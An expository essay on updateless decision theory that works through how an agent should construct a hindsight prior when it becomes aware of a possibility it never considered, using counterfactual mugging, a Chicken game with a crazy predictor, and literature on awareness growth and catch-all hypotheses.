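# Constructing the prior an agent would have held had it been aware from the start

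## The agent, its starting probabilities and the hypothesis it missed

In decision theory, an updateless agent chooses a complete plan by the probabilities it held before it observed anything, and then follows that plan whatever it observes. In most accounts of rational choice, the agent instead revises its probabilities in light of evidence and picks the act that looks best by the revised ones. An updateless agent depends much more on its starting probabilities, because nothing it sees later changes them. This causes trouble when the agent thinks of a possibility it had never conceived of, because its starting probabilities contain no number for it. One proposal is that the agent should construct the starting probabilities it would have held had it been aware of the possibility all along, and judge its plans by those. How to construct them is a question for formal epistemology and the economics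 of unawareness as much as for decision theory.

### Choosing a policy in advance

A policy specifies what the agent does in response to each observation it might make. A prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before those observations. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), the best agent is the one whose policy has the highest expected utility under its prior.

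The standard illustration is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which Wei Dai used to introduce the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent has $100. Omega, a being very good at predicting choices, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. If Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

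An agent that sees heads and updates on it compares paying $0 with paying $100 and refuses. The updateless agent pays, because it still gives tails a probability of one half after the coin lands heads. Dai's algorithm has no step that sets the probability of the excluded outcome to 0 and scales up the rest, so the agent's decision depends on its prior. If the agent had started out thinking the coin was heavily biased towards heads, paying would still have been the better policy as long as tails had a probability above 1/101, and the worse policy below that.

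Dai later changed the theory so that the agent optimises the whole mapping from observations to actions at once, instead of each action separately. The wiki entry illustrates why with an agent that sees a coin toss and is offered $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. An agent that works out each action separately may take $10 whichever way the coin lands, if it expects that it would have taken $10 on the other result, whereas an agent that compares whole policies takes the $20.

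McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the corrected version as a formula. For each possible policy f, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over the courses E that events might take, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the weight of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total before it receives any input. When an input X arrives, it looks up f*(X) and does that, with no further calculation of expected utility. The sum covers only the courses of events that the agent can list, so a possibility missing from the list contributes nothing to EU(f), and no later step brings it in.

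Demski (2024) points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that people who discuss puzzles of this kind generally assume an agent whose prior equals the probabilities in the problem description. Outside a puzzle, the agent has no such description and must list the possibilities itself.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

An agent can be uncertain about a possibility only if it has thought of it. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with a conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or go on uprooting the plants by hand. She does not know whether the moth will eat them. That is uncertainty: both answers are on her list and she can attach probabilities to them. It has not crossed her mind that the moth might eat native plants instead and become a pest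 itself. She doesn't think this unlikely; she has no opinion about it at all. (The example comes from Australia in the 1920s, where the moth did destroy the cactus. Other introduced species there turned out badly.)

Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Under this deliberately broad test, early industrialists were unaware of a global greenhouse effect because they lacked the science, and someone choosing a career is unaware that jobs affect health if she knows this but forgets to consider it.

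An agent's awareness state is the set of propositions it can conceive of at a given time. Awareness growth enlarges that set, which is different from learning that one of the propositions is true. If the conservationist reads that moths sometimes start eating native plants, she may begin to consider that possibility without learning whether this moth would do it.

A single discovery can expand an agent's awareness, refine it, or do both. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), someone wonders whether the film at the local cinema is in French or German, and whether it is a thriller or a comedy. Realising that it might be a drama is an expansion, since a drama is incompatible with every genre considered. Realising that the French might be easy or hard to follow is a refinement, since it splits "the film is in French" into finer possibilities.

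### Why conditioning cannot supply the missing number

The standard Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalisation, or conditioning. An agent that learns A, and nothing more, changes its probability for any proposition B to

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) > 0.

Suppose an agent has two incompatible hypotheses, H1 and H2, with P(H1) + P(H2) = 1. It then conceives of H3, which is incompatible with both. The probabilities of incompatible hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1, so if the agent keeps its existing probabilities, it must assign H3 a probability of 0.

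Evidence cannot raise H3's probability above 0. For any evidence E with positive probability, "H3 and E" is no more probable than H3 alone, so it has probability 0, and P(H3 | E) = 0 / P(E) = 0. This holds even after a thousand observations that H3 predicts perfectly and that H1 and H2 predict badly. If H1 and H2 rule the evidence out altogether, then P(E) = 0 and P(H3 | E) is undefined, because the formula divides by zero.

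Before its awareness grew, the agent's probability function did not cover H3, so even treating H3 as having had a probability of 0 slightly understates the problem for conditioning. Steele and Stefánsson describe ordinary learning as constraining an agent's probabilities over a given space of possibilities, and awareness growth as revising that space. Refinement is therefore a problem too, though it leaves no probability stuck at 0. Someone who gave "French" a probability of 0.6 can divide it into 0.5 for easy French and 0.1 for hard French, or 0.3 for each, and conditioning does not determine which division to use.

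The agent could reserve some probability in advance for a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of its explicitly stated hypotheses is true. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism along these lines, treating every case of awareness growth as a refinement. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of "all other ways the world might be" when by assumption it cannot describe some of them. But suppose that it can, and that it reserved 0.05 for the catch-all. When the agent becomes aware of H3, it can now give H3 a probability above 0, but it still has to decide how much of the 0.05 to move to H3, and conditioning does not settle that amount.

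Even where conditioning works, it gives probabilities for use after the evidence has come in. An updateless agent judges its policies by its starting probabilities instead, so it needs one for H3 too.

### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what such an agent should do when its awareness grows. They had in mind advanced AI systems that might rush into commitments to gain a bargaining advantage before conceiving of, say, the other side's ideas of fairness, but the definitions apply to any agent. They use "time 0" for the standpoint from which the agent goes updateless, before the observations of the decision problem. Here, the agent's "old prior" means the probabilities it actually held at time 0, over what it could then conceive.

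An agent is closed-mindedly updateless if it ignores awareness growth and remains committed to its current plan. The advantage is dynamic consistency, since the agent never abandons a plan it made earlier. But it also keeps following a plan made in ignorance after learning what it had missed, which Macé and colleagues regard as clearly undesirable when the prior left out something important. Sometimes the agent cannot follow its plan, as when a player discovers halfway through a board game that the rules forbid the move she had settled on. Macé and colleagues do not think this is very serious, since the agent could switch to the nearest permitted policy, or be open-minded only in such cases.

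An agent is open-mindedly updateless if, when its awareness grows, it revises its prior and uses the revised prior to reconsider its plan. It revises by specifying a new prior over its enlarged awareness state, not by conditioning the old one. Macé and colleagues say that an agent has open-minded priors if, each time its awareness grows, it adopts the probabilities it now thinks it should have assigned at time 0 to everything it can now conceive of. These probabilities are its hindsight prior. They are based on the possibilities the agent is now aware of and its current views about how to weigh them, but not on what it has observed about which possibility is true.

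The version they favour adds a rule for action. Once the agent has formed its hindsight prior, it starts to follow the best policy by that prior among those that prescribe the actions it has already taken. They call this version "ex-ante optimal", since the agent does what would have been best in advance, given the prior it now endorses. The argument for it is that an updateless agent values a commitment because it was the best one from the starting point. Once the agent thinks its old prior lacked a relevant hypothesis, the fact that a policy was best by that prior no longer counts for much.

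Macé and colleagues do not try to settle how to arrive at the hindsight prior. Their model takes the theory of how to set priors as an input, and they leave open what "should have assigned" means and which principles the agent should use to assign probabilities. The candidates they mention include reverse Bayesianism (keeping the ratios between the old probabilities), the principle of indifference and a preference for simple hypotheses. They write that a complete solution would be a procedure that yields a prior for any awareness state, though they expect that it would often take too much computation to carry out. They would also like to let agents revise their priors when they discover better principles for setting them. Demski uses "open-minded" in roughly this wider sense, for an agent that is still finding out which prior is correct.

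### A game of Chicken with two types of predictor

The example that Macé and colleagues use throughout is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. One player is Alice. The other is a predictor, who moves first and whose move Alice sees before making her own. For Alice the outcomes are worth:

- 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, which is her best result
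- −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves
- −10 if both dare and they crash

Two letters are enough to write down a policy for Alice: her action if she sees the predictor swerve, then her action if she sees the predictor dare. With dd she always dares. With ds she dares against a predictor who swerves and swerves against one who dares. (Policies that begin with s never do better than these two, because swerving at a predictor who has already swerved gains her nothing.)

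The normal predictor, N, foresees Alice's policy perfectly and responds in his own interest. If her policy is ds, he dares because he knows she will swerve, and she gets −1. If it is dd, he swerves and she gets 0. So against N she should always dare. Updateless choice does better here because if Alice waited to see N dare before choosing, she would swerve to get −1 rather than −10, and N would foresee that and dare.

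Now add a crazy predictor, C, who dares whatever Alice's policy is. He need not be irrational; he may just have odd preferences, or have committed himself earlier. Let p(C) be Alice's prior probability that she faces C, so that N has probability 1 − p(C). Then

U(dd) = (1 − p(C)) · 0 + p(C) · (−10) = −10p(C)

U(ds) = (1 − p(C)) · (−1) + p(C) · (−1) = −1

With the policy ds, she loses 1 against either type, since both dare. If she always dares, she loses nothing against N and 10 against C. She should swerve when dared if −1 > −10p(C), that is, if p(C) > 1/10. At exactly 1/10 the two policies are equally good.

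Now suppose that Alice starts out aware only of N, rather than of both types. Her old prior gives N a probability of 1, she settles on always daring, and she is certain that the predictor will swerve. Macé and colleagues assume that when he dares instead, the possibility of a crazy predictor occurs to her, though they note that other things might occur to her, such as that her senses have deceived her. Both what she has seen and what she can conceive of now differ from what she planned for, so they treat "sees a dare, aware of N only" and "sees a dare, aware of N and C" as separate points in the game, at which her policy may prescribe different actions.

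A closed-minded Alice acts as though C had never occurred to her, and dares. If the predictor is crazy, they crash. An open-minded Alice asks what p(C) should have been at time 0 and uses the same two formulas as before. If her hindsight prior puts C above 1/10 she swerves, and if it puts C below 1/10 she dares, just as her closed-minded counterpart does. The dare she has just witnessed does not enter into p(C) as evidence that she faces C, because p(C) is a time-0 probability. (A normal predictor who foresees an open-minded Alice swerving can dare on purpose to make her think of C, an exploitation that Macé and colleagues are prepared to accept.)

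Everything therefore hangs on the number for C:

| p(C) in the hindsight prior | Always dare | Swerve when dared | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | −0.2 | −1 | Always dare |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Always dare |
| 0.10 | −1 | −1 | Equally good |
| 0.20 | −2 | −1 | Swerve when dared |
| 0.50 | −5 | −1 | Swerve when dared |

The last row applies if Alice uses the principle of indifference and gives each of the two types a probability of 1/2. Macé and colleagues call that unrealistic. They think it slightly more realistic for her to consider what kinds of evolutionary process shape the reasoning of the players she might meet, and how often such processes would produce a predictor who always dares. If she does this and arrives at one in fifty, the first row applies and she should dare. Both versions of Alice are open-minded and follow the best policy by their hindsight priors,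 yet the first swerves and the second dares. The old prior gives no basis for choosing between them, since it contained only a probability of 1 for N.

Underestimating p(C) can lose Alice more than overestimating it. If p(C) should have been 0.5 and she dares because she put it at 0.05, she loses 4 units of expected utility. If it should have been 0.05 and she swerves because she put it at 0.5, she loses half a unit. The most she can lose is 1 unit from an unjustified swerve and 9 from an unjustified dare. The threshold is the utility lost by swerving divided by the utility lost in a crash, so it changes with the payoffs. If a crash were worth −100 to Alice, the threshold would be 1/100, and she would have to judge whether a type of predictor she had only just thought of should get a probability above or below that.

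## Deciding what "would have held" means

Alice's choice between daring and swerving depends on what p(C) should have been at time 0, which can be understood in several ways. On a biographical reading, it is the probability she would in fact have assigned if she had thought of the crazy predictor then. On a normative reading, it is the probability she now thinks she should have assigned. On a rule-based reading, it is the probability she gets by applying a standing rule for setting priors to everything she can now conceive of.

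The three readings often agree. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, describes someone who knows nothing about his friend Jan's politics and assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three possibilities: that she is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. He then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and has no idea how common either group is. He moves to 1/4 for each of the four positions because that is how he would have set his priors had he known of all four. He divided his probability equally at the start and still thinks that was right, so all three readings give 1/4.

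### A case where the readings disagree

Suppose that at time 0 Alice looked down on people from the predictor's home town, whom she thought too timid to stick to anything. If someone had suggested that one of them might dare whatever she did, she would have given it a probability of 0.01. She has since realised that she had no grounds for this contempt. Given what she knew at time 0 about how people there learn to play, she now thinks 0.2 would have been right. She also has a standing rule that favours simple hypotheses by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra assumption it needs. She counts four more assumptions for C than for N, so C gets 1/16 of N's weight, and p(C) = 1/17, or about 0.06.

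The threshold is 1/10, so the biographical and rule-based answers tell her to dare and the normative answer tells her to swerve.

An advantage of the biographical reading is that Alice can't adjust the answer to suit the policy she would like to follow, because what she would have believed is a fact about her. But it fills the gap in her old prior with 0.01, which reflects her old prejudice. She abandoned her original plan because she no longer endorsed the prior behind it, and she doesn't endorse 0.01 either. There may also be no definite fact about what she would have believed, if it depended on who made the suggestion and how.

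Macé and colleagues define this prior in terms of what the agent now thinks it should have assigned, which fits the normative reading better. A standing rule would make it harder for Alice to judge each new hypothesis in whatever way is convenient, but she still has to say whether she means the rule she had at time 0 or the one she endorses now. Her old rule may have been as prejudiced as her old opinions, and if she uses her present rule, she is following the normative reading more systematically.

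Alice may be able to reconcile 1/17 with 0.2. Her rule counts assumptions and leaves out what she knew about the town. If that knowledge was four times as likely given C as given N, it raises the odds on C from 1/16 to 1/4, a probability of 0.2. If it wasn't, she has to give up either the rule or her judgement of the case. The hindsight prior is best understood in the normative sense, with a rule used to check it.

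### What stays fixed

The counterfactual should change Alice's awareness but leave her evidence as it was at time 0. So if she lost her prejudice by noticing that it had no basis, she can correct for it. But if she lost it by watching forty people from the town play after time 0, her figure of 0.2 reflects that later evidence, and she has to remove its effect.

Reasoning ability is harder to deal with. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory) includes a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a binary digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin toss. An agent that could not calculate the digit at time 0 gives each value a probability of 1/2 and pays. If the agent has since calculated the digit and rebuilds its prior using everything it can now work out, it gives the actual digit a probability of 1 and refuses to pay, as if it had updated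 on a coin toss. If it reasons only as well as it could at time 0, it repeats mistakes it has since learned to avoid. A sensible compromise is for the agent to correct its mistakes in weighing evidence but leave out the results of calculations that determine the outcome of the problem, such as the value of the digit. This still leaves borderline cases, and Macé and colleagues do not explain in detail how to handle logical uncertainty.

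The agent's values should also stay fixed, because a choice depends on probabilities multiplied by utilities. Always daring has an expected utility of −1 if p(C) is 0.10 and a crash is worth −10, and also if p(C) is 0.05 and a crash is worth −20. If Alice has become more afraid of crashing, she could therefore raise p(C) without noticing that only her values had changed. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about values too, which is a separate question from what the prior should have been.

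On the normative reading, the principles for setting priors are the ones Alice accepts now, and she should use the same ones for every hypothesis.

### Where to put time 0

The choice of time 0 determines which evidence the prior includes. Suppose Alice thinks p(C) should have been 0.05 before she heard that her opponent's family had been in an unusual number of crashes. She also thinks this news is three times as likely if he is crazy as if he is not. The news then raises the odds on C from 1/19 to 3/19, so p(C) becomes 3/22, or about 0.14. She should dare if time 0 comes before the news and swerve if it comes after. If she also moved time 0 past the predictor's dare, she would be updating on the dare, and a normal predictor could exploit her as he could any agent that does so.

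*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows something similar with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega flips a biased coin, asks for $10 after heads and pays $100 after tails. Every possible bias is equally likely at first, and Omega shows the agent some practice flips before the real one. If there are 18 practice flips and all come up heads, the probability of heads on the real flip rises from 1/2 to 19/20.

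In one version, Omega's payment after tails depends on what the agent would have done across all the practice results it might have seen. If time 0 comes before the practice, the agent should pay whatever the flips show, since that policy is worth ½ · $100 − ½ · $10 = $45. If time 0 comes after the practice, paying costs an average of $9.50 and brings in at most 0.05 · $100 = $5, so the agent should refuse. In a second version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice flips it saw. Moving time 0 makes no difference here, because an agent that plans before the practice will still plan to pay only if its probability of heads after the flips is below 10/11.

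Demski and colleagues give a reason for an updateless agent not to choose the earliest time 0 it can. An agent with limited computing power starts out with nearly arbitrary beliefs because it hasn't had time to think, so following the plan that looked best by those beliefs would make its behaviour nearly arbitrary too.

In his 2024 essay, Demski also considers letting time 0 move forward. Let P_t be the beliefs the agent would have if it had updated on everything it had observed by time t. At time t, the agent follows the policy that is best according to P_f(t), where f(t) lags behind t but grows without limit. If f(t) always stayed at 0, this would be the original updateless agent, and if f(t) equalled t, the agent would simply update. With a lag, the agent can pay Omega when first asked, but it eventually takes any given fact into account. So if Omega comes back every week to ask for another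 $100 because of the same coin toss, this agent eventually stops paying, while the original updateless agent pays forever. Demski uses this idea to illustrate the conflict between updatelessness and learning, and doesn't claim that agents should follow it.

Alice should choose time 0 before working out p(C). Otherwise she can pick the evidence that gives the answer she wants.

### When a prior loses its authority

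Pettigrew proposes a reason why awareness growth would lead an agent to reconsider its old prior. After finding that the usual arguments for conditioning support conflicting rules when awareness grows, he asks what gives a prior authority over later beliefs. In his view, it has authority because the agent "inhabits" it, or sees the world through it. Its authority can't come from being more rational than every alternative, because he assumes permissivism, the view that the same evidence can rationally support more than one set of probabilities. The prior loses its authority when something makes the agent step outside it, as illness, bereavement, or noticing how arbitrary one's first beliefs were can do.

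Awareness growth frees an agent to replace its current credences, roughly, when the agent sees that they would be different had it known of the new possibility from the beginning. To check this, the agent considers what ur-prior (the probabilities it has before any evidence) it would have adopted over the larger set of possibilities, conditions that ur-prior on all its evidence to date, and compares the result with its current credences. Suppose someone thought that Jan was a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then realises she might be a leftist. He would have started with a credence of 1/4 in each possibility instead of 1/3, so he is free to choose new credences about her politics.

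His opinion of how many white rhinos are left in the wild would have been the same either way, so it keeps its authority. Pettigrew holds that he should leave it alone, since he has learned nothing about rhinos. The loss of authority is usually local because a new possibility seldom bears on more than a few of a person's beliefs. Sceptical hypotheses are an exception. Someone who considers for the first time that the world might have been created five minutes ago, complete with false memories, may lose confidence in nearly everything. Even a local change can alter an updateless agent's whole plan. If p(C) crosses 1/10, Alice has to change hers, even if her beliefs about coins and rhinos stay the same.

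Pettigrew thinks it is a descriptive matter when a credence loses its authority, and that no norm governs when it should. But he accepts that an agent must sometimes change its credences. For example, with a credence of 1/3 in each of the three original positions, Jan's friend would pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative respectively. The friend would break even if Jan held one of those positions and lose £3 if she were a leftist, so he could not make a profit.

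Pettigrew words his test in terms of what the agent would actually have adopted. The prejudiced Alice would have given C only 0.01, so the test would barely reduce her confidence in her old prior. She could still lose confidence in it by reflecting on how she formed it, which Pettigrew also allows. An open-minded agent rebuilds its prior without first losing confidence in the old one, and it leaves out its later evidence, whereas Pettigrew suggests that an agent might condition the new prior on all of that evidence.

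One objection is that an agent free to drop its credences can do worse than it needed to, however things turn out. Suppose it gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.2 and later, with no new evidence, 0.6. If the penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the error, its two penalties add up to 0.80 if it rains and 0.40 if it doesn't. Had it said 0.4 both times, the totals would have been 0.72 and 0.32. Pettigrew replies that by the later time the agent can't change its earlier credence to 0.4, and that sticking with 0.2 is not guaranteed to be better than changing. This reply is awkward for an updateless agent, which normally chooses as if it could still decide its whole plan. However, an agent could not have planned at time 0 for a hypothesis it had never conceived of.

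### An agent that is still finding out which prior it endorses

Demski thinks an agent may never have settled on a prior. He uses an example called Lizard World to show the danger of trusting whatever prior one has. Suppose an agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to being on Earth and 1/2 to being in a world run by lizards, who value updating for its own sake. The lizards give an agent a large reward if its policy is the one an updating agent would follow (leaving aside their own offer, which is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging).

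On Earth, Omega offers the original bet, in which a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more on average than a policy of refusing. If the lizards' reward for refusing is worth more than that, the updateless agent refuses, even though it can see that it is on Earth. No further evidence against the lizards will change its mind. Even if the probability of Lizard World is one in a million, a reward worth about $4.95 billion is enough to make the agent refuse. Demski points out that agents need broad priors to learn, and that broad priors give some weight to many strange worlds.

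He then imagines someone objecting that the lizards give the updateless agent a good reason to refuse. An agent that updates is dynamically inconsistent, so it has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't update. If it instead excludes worlds like this from its prior, it needs some reason to think that reality excludes them. It has to trust its own prior, which is its best description of reality.

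Demski replies that a reason from the prior is only as good as the prior. An agent can also trust beliefs it can't yet write down, as when Alice thinks Bob is better informed because he has seen more of the evidence. He asks the interlocutor to imagine building an AI when people know exactly what humans value but have only narrowed the human prior down to two candidates. Acting on an even mixture of the two might be catastrophic, judged by the correct one. The interlocutor agrees that the AI should find out which candidate is correct and act on that. Demski says people are in the same position with their own priors. He describes this as uncertainty about which beliefs they normatively endorse, rather than about which beliefs they have.

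Another part of his reply is out of date. In 2024 he said he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would choose to stay as they are, but Demski and colleagues sketched some such theorems in 2025. The simplest assumes that an agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification is then exactly as good as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This helps the interlocutor a little, but the agent still judges every policy by its existing prior, and the theorem doesn't address whether that prior is any good.

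If there is a correct prior, accuracy can't be the only standard for it. Once the coin has landed heads, the most accurate prior is the one that gave heads probability 1, and an agent with that prior refuses to pay Omega. Demski tentatively suggests calling a toss fair if it belongs naturally to a sequence in which about half the tosses come up heads and the agent can find no pattern to exploit. In Alice's case, p(C) would be the proportion of crazy predictors in a natural sequence of opponents, and she would have to decide whether that sequence includes all drivers or only those from her opponent's town.

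In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) makes a more concrete proposal, in which the hypotheses bargain over the policy, with what an updating agent would do as the fallback. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback, so no hypothesis does worse than it would have under updating. Demski works this out for uncertainty about values and believes, but does not show, that it carries over to uncertainty about the correct prior. The resulting policy is optimal by some prior, which he calls "fair" to distinguish it from the agent's "honest" one. The fair prior is a doubtful guide to p(C), because its weights reflect how much each hypothesis stands to gain as well as how credible it was at time 0. The method also stays at the fallback if two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences, since no other policy can benefit both.

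An agent may also change its mind about the principles behind its prior. Macé and colleagues would allow this, though they aren't sure better principles exist. If Alice replaced the principle of indifference with her simplicity rule, p(C) would fall from 1/2 to 1/17 and she would switch from swerving to daring, without any new evidence or hypothesis. She should therefore apply the new principle to every type of predictor she can think of, and be able to defend it without mentioning that she has just seen this predictor dare.

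## Redrawing the space of possibilities

Before Alice can work out what probability C should have had at time 0, she has to work out how C relates to what she already believed. Her old prior assigned probabilities to sentences such as "the predictor is normal" and "the predictor dares". She needs to know what those sentences cover now that she can conceive of another kind of predictor. This step involves no probabilities, but a mistake here will distort every probability she assigns afterwards.

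### Possibilities as lists of true and false

Steele and Stefánsson build an agent's possibilities out of the propositions it is aware of, so they don't have to assume that it can survey every way the world might be. The construction goes as follows:

1. The agent has a finite set of basic propositions, which are simple facts containing no "and", "or" or "not". Suppose Alice's are "N" (the predictor is normal), "dares" and "swerves".
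2. Each way of marking every basic proposition true or false is a candidate possibility. Three basic propositions give 2³ = 8 candidates.
3. The agent strikes out the candidates it regards as inconsistent. Alice thinks that the predictor makes exactly one move and that he must be N, the only type she knows of. Two candidates survive, "N and dares" and "N and swerves".
4. Each proposition goes with the set of surviving possibilities in which it is true, and its negation goes with the rest.

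For Alice at this stage, "not N" corresponds to the empty set, so it is as much a contradiction as a predictor who both dares and swerves.

Now C occurs to her. Four basic propositions, each true or false, give 16 candidates. A predictor has one type and makes one move, and C never swerves, so three candidates remain.

| Sentence | Possibilities before | Possibilities after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | N and dares; N and swerves | N and dares; N and swerves |
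| The predictor dares | N and dares | N and dares; C and dares |
| Not N | None | C and dares |
| The predictor dares or swerves | N and dares; N and swerves | All three |

Steele and Stefánsson treat each row as a single proposition whose set of possibilities depends on the agent's awareness state. Before C occurred to Alice, "N" and "the predictor dares or swerves" both corresponded to the set of all possibilities, so each had to have probability 1. Now that she is aware of C, "the predictor dares or swerves" still covers every possibility and keeps probability 1, but N doesn't, so its probability can be lower.

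The result depends on what the agent regards as consistent and on which propositions are basic in its language. Steele and Stefánsson accept this because they want to describe the agent's own view of the world.

### Adding a type and splitting a type

The model also gives a test for telling expansion from refinement. The length of a possibility is the number of basic propositions that are true in it. Adding C takes Alice from two possibilities to three, all of length two. This is an expansion, because there are more possibilities and none has become longer.

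Suppose she then realizes that a normal predictor might work either by scanning her brain or by studying records of her past games. "N and dares" splits into "N, dares and scan" and "N, dares and records", and "N and swerves" splits the same way. She doesn't split C, who dares whatever he foresees. She now has five possibilities, four of which have length three. This is a refinement, because there are more possibilities and some are longer than the ones they replace.

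In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson add the condition that a pure refinement must change every old possibility. Alice's case would then not count as a pure refinement, since "C and dares" stays the same. Nor would their own example, in which someone choosing between renting and buying a flat realises that interest rates might rise. They assume that this matters only to a buyer, so the possibilities in which the person rents stay the same. Their article on belief revision omits the condition, and its definition works better.

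### Finding the old propositions in the new space

Romanovskiy's (2022) Amsterdam master's thesis, *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, gives rules for matching old propositions to new ones, using a device borrowed from the philosopher Joe Roussos. Every old proposition has exactly one counterpart in the new space, and no two share a counterpart. "And" and "or" carry over, so the counterpart of "A or B" is the counterpart of A joined by "or" to the counterpart of B. "Not" doesn't have to carry over, and the proposition that covered every old possibility doesn't have to cover every new one. Otherwise "N", which once covered everything Alice could conceive of, would have to cover C as well.

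These rules still allow some bad matches. If Alice splits N into "scan" and "records", she could match her old N to "scan" alone and treat predictors who use records as something she had never considered. Romanovskiy excludes this because a proposition that splits should be matched to all of its parts together. That reason is a judgement about the case and doesn't follow from the formal rules.

The judgement can be difficult. So far C has been outside N, which is right if Alice took a "normal" predictor to be one who foresees her policy and responds in his own interest. But if she meant only a predictor who foresees her policy, her old N already included some crazy predictors, those who foresee it perfectly and dare anyway. Discovering them is then a refinement, and her old probability of 1 covered both kinds together. She has to decide what N meant before she can use its old probability.

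### Whether to list "none of the above"

Alice could have avoided an expansion by putting "some other type" on her list from the start. When C occurred to her, this catch-all would have split into C and the types she still hadn't thought of. The statistician G.A. Barnard raised the underlying problem in a discussion with Leonard Savage, published in 1962 and reprinted as Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*. He argued that probabilities add up to 1 only over a complete list, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data.

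In a 1970 paper, the philosopher Abner Shimony was an early advocate of listing a catch-all for theories that nobody had stated, though he apparently did not reserve a definite amount of probability for it. Romanovskiy reports that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a prior at all, and de Canson quotes him as confining probability calculations to a "local" universe of discourse set by the investigation at hand. Others did assign probabilities to unstated theories. Patrick Maher, writing in 1995, identified them by the order in which people would formulate them, so that an agent could bet on "the next theory" without knowing its content.

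Steele and Stefánsson have doubts about the catch-all because it is whatever is left after subtracting the stated hypotheses from the whole, and they suspect there may be no coherent whole for the agent to grasp. They concede that people have credences about plenty of things they can't spell out, and that vagueness is a matter of degree. So they allow a narrower catch-all, which they call subjective, for the possibilities an agent suspects it has left out. They don't require every agent to have one, since some agents don't suspect they have left anything out.

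An outside observer could add the missing possibility to such an agent's list, with an implicit probability of 0. Steele and Stefánsson see no need for this when the aim is to describe the agent's own perspective. But Alice can now view her earlier self as an outside observer would, and can add C to her old list. She shouldn't copy the 0 into her hindsight prior, because it only reflects that she hadn't thought of C.

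De Canson replies that the catch-all comes from ordinary negation. Suppose someone wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. Standard Bayesianism requires her to have an attitude to the negation of anything she considers, so she must have one to "it is neither a novel nor poems". Unless she thinks no other kind of book is possible, that negation is a catch-all. The full space consists of whatever is possible, so it doesn't grow when she thinks of a new possibility. When she thinks of short stories, "other" divides into "stories" and a smaller "other", while "novel" and "poems" stay as they were. On this view, all awareness growth is refinement, in which the agent learns to tell apart possibilities it had lumped together.

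De Canson also answers the objection that nobody could assign a probability to "other" without knowing what it contains. If the giver loves experimental writing, it may be easy to judge that the book is probably neither a novel nor poems, and much harder to say which of those two is more likely. A physicist who knows how many theories have failed can be confident that the true one hasn't been stated yet. A layperson who hears that the candidates are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand them no better than "something else". These cases show that catch-alls are not uniquely hard to assess, though not that every agent has one.

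The difficult case for De Canson is someone convinced that every book is either a novel or poems. She treats this as a failure to recognise what is possible, an old problem for Bayesians that isn't specific to awareness growth. Alice was in this position when N was the only type she could conceive of. If that was a mistake, correcting it means giving "not N" some probability in the hindsight prior, and Alice still has to work out how much.

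Romanovskiy takes an intermediate view. An agent's list of hypotheses should include "none of the above" if the agent has any attitude to it, even a credence of 0. Otherwise it can be left off, and Romanovskiy rejects two arguments for always including it. One, from the philosopher Michael Strevens, concerns a bet that costs the agent everything it owns if none of its hypotheses is true, and pays nothing if one of them is. An agent without this catch-all seems committed to accepting the bet. Romanovskiy imagines offering it to Liudmila, who expects an anniversary dinner at an Indonesian, Surinamese or Italian restaurant. He replies that the offer itself would make her think of other restaurants, and she could then turn it down.

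The other argument, which de Canson made earlier, is that nobody should be certain of something that only experience could settle until experience has settled it. Romanovskiy answers that Liudmila's probability of 1 for her three restaurants is a working assumption within a limited inquiry, and that she can lower it as soon as she thinks of a Mexican restaurant.

In his reply to Strevens, he excuses agents who have had no reason to doubt their lists. Alice no longer has that excuse. She is building a hindsight prior because her list turned out to be incomplete. It would be odd for her to assume that the new list is complete, so she has good reason to include "some other type" this time. It can be the subjective kind, so she doesn't need to make sense of everything that is logically possible.

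### How much room the old prior leaves

Suppose Alice had listed "some other type" at time 0 and given it probability 0.05, with 0.95 for N. If she keeps both numbers, C can get at most the 0.05 she gave to "some other type". This is below the threshold of 1/10, so her old prior is enough to determine that she dares.

Without a catch-all, N had a probability of 1 because it was the only type on the list. That puts no upper limit on the probability of C. Alice can give C a probability of 0.02 and dare, or 0.2 and swerve. Neither number conflicts with any comparison in her old prior, which had no other types to compare N with.

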